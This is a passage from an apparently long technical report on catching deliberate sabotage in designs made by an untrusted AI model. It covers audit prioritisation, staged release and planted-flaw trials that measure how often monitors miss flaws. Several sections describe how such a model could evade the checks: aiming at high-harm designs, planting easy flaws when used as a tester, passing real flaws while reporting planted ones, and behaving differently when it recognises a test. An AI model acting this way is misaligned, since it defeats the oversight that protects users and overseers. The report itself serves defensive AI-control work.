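| Field record | 3 years | 7,200 | 72 |

Late results are also harder to learn from. If the firm changes its AI model every six months, a design that fails after three years came from a model six versions old. Adjusting the monitor to catch that flaw may not help much with current designs.

Avenhaus's model of interim inspections shows how delay weakens deterrence. An inspector always discovers a violation at the end of the year, but the violator gains in proportion to the time it stays hidden. If a full year would bring a gain of d, the loss on discovery must be at least d to make the violation unprofitable. If an extra inspection halfway through the year never misses a violation or raises a false alarm, it cuts the maximum hidden time to six months and the necessary loss to half of d. If it catches only 60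 per cent of violations, the best time for it is 37.5 per cent of the way through the year, and the necessary loss is 62.5 per cent of d.

Even an imperfect early check can make a large difference. For example, a firm can take a few brackets back from customers after three months, cut them open and look for small cracks, rather than wait for one to break in use.

### Where the next audit should go

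These considerations lead to a simple rule: spend the next audit where it averts the most expected harm for its cost. For each design and type of audit, the firm calculates:

value = p × a × H / cost

Here p is the chance that the design is flawed, a is the chance that the audit finds the flaw, and H is the harm that finding it now would avert. Four invented examples show how the rule works:

| Design | p | a | H | Cost of audit | Value |
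|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control board for a heater | 0.5% | 80% | $5 million | $4,000 | 5.0 |
| Chip block before manufacture | 1% | 60% | $10 million | $30,000 | 2.0 |
| New hinge | 5% | 90% | $100,000 | $6,000 | 0.75 |
| Shelf bracket | 2% | 90% | $20,000 | $500 | 0.72 |

The heater board comes first for auditing, although it is the least suspicious of the four. The hinge is ten times as likely to be flawed, but its audit costs more than the harm it prevents on average.

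The rule also helps in choosing the type of audit. Suppose the heater board's $4,000 audit is an expert review, and a $20,000 prototype test would catch 95 per cent of flaws, including all those the review catches. After the review, the prototype test would add only 15 percentage points, worth $3,750, so the $20,000 is better spent on another design.

H should exclude harm that a later check would prevent anyway. H grows with the number of units the firm will sell before it would otherwise discover the flaw. For the ignition switch, H would have been low if the engineers had counted only the inconvenience of a stalled car, and very high if they had also counted the airbags failing to deploy.

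The least reliable number is p, because it comes from the monitor, whose catch rate can vary greatly between domains. If the true p for the shelf bracket were five times higher, the bracket's value would rise to 3.6, above the chip's. A saboteur might also prefer the designs with the highest H. The firm should therefore set a minimum p for safety-critical designs, however innocent they look.

The firm should reserve a minimum number of audits to assign at random instead of by the rule. With 500 designs and 25 audits, it might assign 20 by value and draw five at random from the remaining 480 designs. If 80 of those are safety-critical and each is four times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary design, a critical design has about a 2.8 per cent chance of being audited and an ordinary one about 0.7 per cent.

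These chances are small, but random audits also let the firm estimate how many of the remaining designs are flawed, which it cannot learn from the rule's audits of the highest-scoring designs. If the firm audits five randomly chosen designs a month, each with an equal chance of selection, and finds no flaws in a year, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 4.9 per cent of the remaining designs are flawed. If the chances are unequal, it has to adjust the estimate. After any audit finds a flaw, the firm should also raise p for similar designs and recalculate the values.

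### A measured case with RTL

*When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (Pan, Zheng et al., 2026) measured a small version of this choice. One model writes RTL from a specification. Once the code compiles, another model, Jev, scores how well it implements the specification, from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.80, the software accepts the design without testing it. Otherwise, the first model writes a test, and the software accepts the design if it passes or tries to repair or replace it if it fails.

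On 312 tasks, the software accepted 56.4 per cent of the first designs (about 176) without testing them, and 96.0 per cent of those were correct, leaving about seven wrong. The published success rates imply that about 72 of all the first designs were wrong, so the score flagged roughly 90 per cent of the wrong designs and wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of the correct ones.

This system's estimated cost was 11.0 to 14.3 per cent lower than that of a system that tested every design, depending on when the firm bought computing time. It was more accurate on two of the three benchmarks and 0.3 percentage points less accurate on the third. On one benchmark, using a more lenient general-purpose model as the judge raised the share of designs that skipped testing from 58.1 to 78.8 per cent. This reduced the cost only from $0.00123 to $0.00115 a task, and the share of correct final designs fell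 from 82.3 to 77.6 per cent.

Pan and colleagues also compared repairing a failed design with generating a new one from the specification. Among 32 failed designs with intermediate scores, repair fixed eight and regeneration fixed four. Among 24 with low scores, repair fixed six and regeneration fixed seven. These groups are too small to show which method is better, but choosing the mix of repair and regeneration by score produced more correct final designs than either method alone.

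In this experiment, a wrong acceptance only lowered the benchmark score. If 4 per cent of untested chips were wrong and each mistake wasted a $10 million mask set, the average loss would be $400,000 per untested chip. Skipping a test that finds those mistakes would make sense only if the test cost more than that. The experiment also covered only accidental errors. With an untrusted designer, the firm should test a random share of the high-scoring designs as well, and having the same model regenerate a design would not count as deferring to a trusted source.

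### Releasing in stages

A firm can also reduce the harm from learning the truth late by committing less beforehand. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* quotes an industry expert who expects a new AI chip company to prove its design on a cheaper manufacturing process before paying for the most advanced one. This tests the logic in real hardware, though the final chip will differ in speed and power.

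Littlewood and Strigini mention that systems nobody can fully validate in advance could face less strict requirements early in their operational life. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A firm can reduce the risk by first using a new bracket where its failure would hurt nobody.

Their formula for trouble-free operation gives a rough guide to the size of each stage. Suppose 100 brackets have each worked for 1,000 hours without a failure, a total of 100,000 unit-hours. The chance of a first failure is 50 per cent if the next stage adds another 100,000 unit-hours, and 20 per cent if it adds 25,000. These figures are pessimistic because they ignore everything else the firm knows, but they support increasing use in proportion to the failure-free hours already recorded.

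Total hours of use can be misleading for parts that wear out. A thousand brackets used for one month each have the same total as one bracket used for 83 years, but none of the thousand is old enough to show slow fatigue. The firm should therefore run a few units harder than any customer would, so that they wear out first. A deliberate flaw may still not appear at an early stage, so the firm should continue the random audits even after a good result.

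Releasing a product in stages limits the losses from a hidden flaw but gives up sales in the meantime. Suppose a firm could sell 10,000 units a month, and a flaw would become visible after six months. A full release would put 60,000 units in use by then, while a first stage of 500 would leave 59,500 unsold. If the design is flawed and each recalled unit costs $200, the small stage saves $11.9 million. If the firm loses $20 of profit on each unsold unit, the delay costs $1.19 million, so staging is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 10 per cent. If each faulty unit causes $2,000 of harm instead of $200, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

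Reversible choices can lower these costs. A bolted bracket is easier to replace than a welded one, and serial numbers let the firm find the affected units. If the firm keeps a trusted substitute in production, it can fit that instead. Audits are most valuable just before a step that is expensive to undo, such as ordering masks, cutting a mould or pouring a foundation.

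## Testing the whole arrangement with planted flaws

A firm that monitors, analyses and audits its designs still does not know how often a deliberate flaw would get past all of these checks. Most published catch rates measure how well a single check catches accidental errors. The firm cannot wait for real sabotage, so it has to plant flaws in its own designs and count how many the checks find.

### Planters, checkers and record-keepers

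Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a simple version of this test for software in 1972. As *Software Quality* describes it, one member of the test team inserts a known number of faults into a program and the others try to find them. A firm with an untrusted designer needs three teams.

The planting team takes sound designs, puts one flaw in each and records its location and the harm it would do. The checking team runs the usual monitoring, analyses and audits without knowing which designs contain flaws, or how many. The record-keeping team keeps the list of planted flaws, mixes the flawed designs with sound ones and makes sure nobody builds a flawed one.

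Checkers who know where to look give misleading results. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2018) followed an open trial of weld inspection with a blind one, partly because inspectors who know a flaw's location may be biased in measuring its size.

The record-keepers guard against planted flaws being left in the released design. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* quotes a standard guide to software engineering, which warns that inserting faults brings "the obvious risk of leaving them there". For circuit boards, Dumont and colleagues put the cost of a new manufacturing run at tens of thousands of dollars and the delay at weeks to months. The record-keepers should therefore control the last step before release, where software can compare every outgoing file with the list of planted flaws and block any match. Neither the checkers nor the untrusted model should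 have access to the list.

The record-keepers also have to confirm that each planted flaw is harmful and that each sound design is sound. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined AI-written software faults that the tests had missed, and found that some revealed real gaps in the tests while others were not faults at all. Seven were ambiguous because the task description did not specify what the program should do. Supposedly sound examples need the same care, since *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) found that around 10 per cent of the cases in each RTL benchmark it examined were ambiguous. If a "sound" design contains an accidental flaw, a correct flag will count as a false alarm.

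Signs of editing could also reveal which designs contain a flaw. To test its scoring software, *CivilCADBench* (2026) damaged reference drawings, for example by changing one digit in 10 per cent of the dimensions, but also made a harmless change by shifting a whole page by 3 mm. A firm can likewise make harmless edits to its sound designs, so that signs of editing do not give away the flawed ones.

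### Who can play the saboteur

Experienced engineers are the obvious people to plant the flaws, but they can plant only flaws they can think of. If the checks catch all of these, the firm has learned how well it would do against a saboteur of about the same skill. It has learned little about how it would do against an untrusted model that knows more than the engineers, which might produce a flaw that none of them would recognise.

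Other AI models can supply more flaws. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models object to flawed questions, used three models to produce about 12,000 candidates. However, somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real. If experts do this by judgement alone, they will discard the flaws they do not understand, and the trial will again be limited by what they know. A solver or a physical test can confirm some flaws that the experts would have missed.

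The untrusted model itself would be the most realistic source of planted flaws. If any of its flaws get through, the checks have a gap. If the checks catch them all, that is only weak evidence that they work, because the model may have deliberately planted easy ones.

A firm can partly make up for less skilled planters by telling them exactly how the checks work, which a real saboteur might not know. It can also weaken the checks on purpose, for instance by using an older trusted model as the monitor and junior engineers as auditors. If the catch rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent when expert planters face the weaker team, the firm can roughly estimate how quickly its protection declines as the skill gap grows, although it has to extrapolate to a designer better than every expert.

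### Five classes of flaw

The planting team needs a plan, or it will probably choose the flaws that are easiest to insert. One way to organise the plan is by the kind of check that each flaw calls for:

| Class of flaw | Check it calls for | How the record-keepers can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient margin | A strength, heat or circuit analysis with trusted inputs | A second, independent analysis |
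| Conditions outside the analysed load cases | Load cases from human-written requirements, including some the designer has not seen | An analysis with the missing condition added |
| Ageing | Analysis of fatigue, wear or corrosion, and accelerated tests | Field records or a test to failure |
| Interfaces between subsystems | Analysis and testing of the assembled product | An analysis of both subsystems together |
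| Wrong supporting data | Comparison with the manufacturer's documents and the purchase order | The original document |

A trial tests only the classes of flaw that are planted in it. The checker that found all 15 violations Song planted has a rule for each of them, so the result doesn't cover other classes, such as ageing and false supporting data.

Ageing flaws are the hardest class to include, because a planted fatigue flaw may take months to confirm. A firm could instead use its own past designs that failed in service, with the corrected versions as the sound counterparts.

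### Sixty flaws and none missed

Suppose the checks catch all 60 planted flaws. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because the trial may have been lucky. The formula for physical tests without a failure applies here too, with caught flaws in place of surviving units. If the checks catch all n flaws, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

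For 60 flaws, this is 4.9 per cent. A good approximation is 3/n. A few misses raise the limit quickly, and small trials establish very little:

| Flaws planted | Flaws missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 22% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 2 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

Even if each planted flaw has only a 5 per cent chance of being missed, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will get through.

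The limit applies only to flaws like those in the trial. If the 60 flaws are divided equally among the five classes, each class has 12, and catching all 12 is still compatible with a miss rate of 22 per cent in that class. To show a miss rate of at most 5 per cent in every class, the firm needs 59 flaws in each, or 295 in total. Each of those five limits has its own 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so to be 95 per cent confident in all five at once, the firm needs about 90 flaws per class.

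### Why average catch rates mislead

Suppose a trial contains equal numbers of flaws from two classes. A solver catches 90 per cent of class A and none of class B, so its average catch rate is 45 per cent. A monitor catches 20 per cent of both. Multiplying the average miss rates gives:

0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44

This suggests that 44 per cent of flaws get through. But a saboteur who plants only class B flaws would get 80 per cent of them through, because the solver catches none and the monitor misses 80 per cent. In class A, only 8 per cent would get through (0.10 × 0.80).

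The averages also cannot show which monitor would be the best addition to the solver. All three monitors in this table have an average catch rate of 20 per cent, and the multiplication gives 44 per cent for each of them. The table assumes that within a class, the monitor and the solver miss flaws independently:

| Monitor's catch rate in class A | Monitor's catch rate in class B | Missed in class A | Missed in class B | Actual average missed |
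|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 8% | 80% | 44% |
| 40% | 0% | 6% | 100% | 53% |
| 0% | 40% | 10% | 60% | 35% |

The last monitor is the most useful because it can catch flaws that the solver can't detect. A firm should therefore run each planted flaw through the whole arrangement, report the miss rate for each class of flaw, and judge the arrangement by the highest of those rates.

The worst class also determines what the firm can conclude from finding no sabotage. If 44 per cent of flaws get through, finding no sabotage in a year rules out four or more deliberate flaws with 95 per cent confidence, but at 80 per cent it rules out only 14 or more.

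*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with the same pattern. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each made up of a valid problem and a copy with one value or assumption changed to make it physically impossible. Two independent methods had to agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million, and both confirmed each flaw.

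Three recent models accepted 12 of the 90 flawed problems they received, a miss rate of 13 per cent. Eight of those misses came from one of the five problem families, in which a gauge reading contradicts the way a beam must move. The models missed 44 per cent of the flawed problems in that family (8 of 18) and under 6 per cent in the other four (4 of 72). The contradictory gauge reading resembles wrong supporting data.

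Nuclear power plant inspectors have similar weak spots. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports on seven field teams that searched pipe welds for implanted cracks. The teams did best on clad ferritic steel and worst on cast stainless steel.

### Error seeding and mutation testing

Mills wanted to estimate how many faults remain in a program. If testers have found a certain share of the planted faults, they have presumably found about the same share of the real ones. In an example from Simon Fraser University, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The estimated total is 219 / 0.73, or 300, so about 81 real faults remain.

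This calculation is less useful for sabotage, because the firm will probably have found no deliberate flaws, and zero divided by any catch rate is zero. The share of planted flaws found is the more useful figure.

Mutation testing plants flaws automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these mutants that the tests detect, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. The 72 altered circuits in *EquivSVA* are an example from chip design.

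According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), mutation testing rests on two hypotheses from 1978. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are small deviations. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which detect simple faults also detect most complex ones. Both are reasonable for accidental faults, but a saboteur has no reason to stay close to a correct design, and the coupling effect is doubtful for a flaw chosen because the tests would not detect it.

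Mutants have limits even as stand-ins for accidental faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) calls them a valid substitute for real faults in many settings, but warns that the changes usually used to create them may include too many simple arithmetic and logical errors. AI-written mutants may be better. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites a study in which mutants written by GPT-4 improved the detection of real faults by nearly 30 per cent over the best rule-based method.

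### Forty changes in four chips

The closest precedent in hardware used finished chips. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether microscope images could reveal changes that a dishonest factory had made to a chip. One team had the designs of four real chips, and another had to find the changes without knowing what they were or where.

Nobody could alter the chips after manufacture, so the planting team altered the design files instead. If it removed a cell (a small block of logic) from the file, the real chip appeared to contain an extra one. This method is useful for other products too, because it creates the same mismatch as altering the object, and nobody has to build anything dangerous. For example, a team could alter the drawing of a defect-free bracket to test whether inspectors compare parts with drawings properly.

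The checking team ground and etched each chip from the back, photographed its lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare each cell with the file:

| Chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 36 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 26 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 58 hours |
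| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 40 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes (92.5 per cent), with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where the team caught only three of six changes. With so few examples, the true catch rate there could be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says that a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on this chip, and that better microscopes and a clean room should help.

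Only a small share of cells trigger false alarms, but checking the false alarms on the 28 nm chip would take an expert 30 hours at five minutes each. The planted changes were also in randomly chosen positions, whereas a saboteur might choose positions deliberately.

Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay later trained a neural network to turn noisy microscope images of one chip into clean outlines (*DEEP-LENS*, 2026). They then changed shapes in the reference layout at random. Their method detected about 91 per cent of the simulated additions and at least 97 per cent of the simulated deletions, but they give no false alarm rate for this test.

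Both methods check whether the chip matches its layout, so they would miss a flaw that an untrusted model put in the layout itself.

### If the planted flaws are unrepresentative

Real sabotage may look nothing like the flaws a team plants, so a good result is only limited evidence that the checks would catch it. But if the checks miss half of the planted flaws in one class, the firm knows it has a gap there, whatever a real saboteur would do.

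Firms can make the planted flaws more realistic by including real failures. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, took cracked and sound pipes from operating plants and had five industry teams inspect them by ultrasound. The cracks had grown in real use, so nobody had to guess what a realistic crack looks like. A firm could use past failures in its own products the same way.

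It is also possible to measure how closely a planted flaw resembles a real one. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) does this for software with the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that detect a mutant with the tests that detect a real fault:

similarity = tests that detect both / √(tests that detect the mutant × tests that detect the real fault)

A firm could count engineering checks in the same way. If four checks flag the planted flaw, nine flag an old failure and three flag both, the similarity is 3 / √(4 × 9), or 0.5. If planted flaws nearly always score close to zero, they are probably a poor guide to the firm's real failures. A high score shows only that the planted flaws resemble past failures, so the planting team should also include flaws unlike any in the firm's records.

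Some of the firm's checks may catch a planted flaw but miss the same flaw if the untrusted model introduced it. Suppose the model produces three brackets for the same specification and an engineer weakens one. Resampling will easily reveal the difference, but a model deliberately weakening brackets might have weakened all three. The planting team should therefore put the flaw in every sample or leave resampling out of the trial. The team also has to rewrite the designer's written justification to match the flawed version. Otherwise, a monitor can find the flaw by comparing the justification with the design.

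### If the model behaves differently during the trial

An AI model may behave well when it recognises a test. This matters less for planted flaws than for tests of whether a model would sabotage anything, because people insert the flaws and the trial measures whether the checks find them. For example, whether a solver finds a thin wall does not depend on how the designing model behaves.

If one of the checkers is an untrusted model, it might report planted flaws and pass real ones, so the trial should use the same files, instructions and canonical form as everyday work. The firm should also calculate the catch rate without that model's flags and rely on this lower figure.

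Results can shift even without any intent to deceive. In three runs on the 30 flawed mechanics problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29. When Yang and Wang repeated the test about a day later with the same instructions, it rejected only 12. They could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its answers varied that much.

The answer form made an even larger difference. In the later test, the model could mark a problem "solved" or "cannot solve". When the choices were "solved" and "flawed", and the model had to give the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 rejected all 30. With the new form, however, three of the four models tested solved fewer of the valid problems. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, went from 24 to 19 out of 30.

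The form matters partly because a model can find a flaw without reporting it in the right place. In 11 of the 12 original misses, the model described the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as "solved". An engineer reading the full reply would see the warning, but software that checks only the status would miss it. A trial therefore has to include every step between the monitor and the release. A flaw should count as caught only if somebody stops the design, because a design can fail a test and still be released, as the General Motors ignition switch was.

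These were text problems for models without tools, so the exact rates do not transfer to designs. The variation is still a good reason to repeat the trial whenever the firm changes a model, an instruction or a form.

### A first trial on circuit boards

Published work on physical designs falls well short of such a trial. Dumont and colleagues demonstrate their review system on a board with planted connection errors but report no catch rate. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of AI agents that report faulty CAD work as finished, leaves open whether engineers would notice the errors.

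Circuit boards are a good place to start because a netlist is readable, many flaws can be confirmed with only a simulation or a datasheet, and the trial can end before anyone orders a board. Srinivasan and Turnbull provide eight open-source boards with 25 to 262 components, enough for a rehearsal. A full trial needs other boards as well, because eight cannot represent the variety of a firm's work and the models may have trained on public designs.

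A credible trial could start with 60 boards that the untrusted model designed and experts have examined and found sound. The planters make five flawed versions of each board, one for each class of flaw. Each class then has 60 flaws, all on different boards, which is enough for the 5 per cent limit if none gets through. With the originals, this makes 360 files. Each expert should see only one version of a board, because someone who has seen another version could spot the difference from memory. If planting and confirming a flaw takes half a day, the 300 flaws will take 150 working days.

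The firm also needs a realistic false alarm rate. If the checkers received the 360 files as an ordinary month's work, five out of six would be flawed, and ten audits would be far too few. It is better to set the flagging threshold beforehand on sound designs, so that the checks flag no more of them than the experts can audit. Sixty sound boards are too few for this, because if the checks flag three of them, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. With 300 sound designs and 15 flags, the range narrows to roughly 3 to 8 per cent.

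Before the trial begins, the record-keepers should write down the thresholds, the instructions to every model and the definition of a catch. They should also plan a comparison with random audits at the same budget to show how much the monitors add. Several groups of auditors should take part, because performance varied widely between teams in another NRC study of weld inspection, even though conditions were easier than in the field.

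A smaller pilot, with 20 flaws in each class, can find the worst gaps first. Even if a check catches all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent, but it takes far fewer flaws to identify a poor check. If five of the first ten flaws in a class get through, the true miss rate is at least 22 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the firm should improve the check before planting any more.

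A mechanical trial would follow the same plan with parts whose behaviour engineers already know well, such as the jet-engine brackets in *SimJEB*. Confirming the flaws would take longer, especially those that appear with ageing, and some could be confirmed only by testing a physical specimen, which the record-keepers would then destroy.

After the first trial, the firm can keep planting a few flaws in its everyday work. If it plants two a month and none of the 24 gets through in a year, the miss rate is probably at most 12 per cent. That estimate is too imprecise to replace a full trial, but a sudden run of misses would show that a new model or a changed instruction has weakened the checks.
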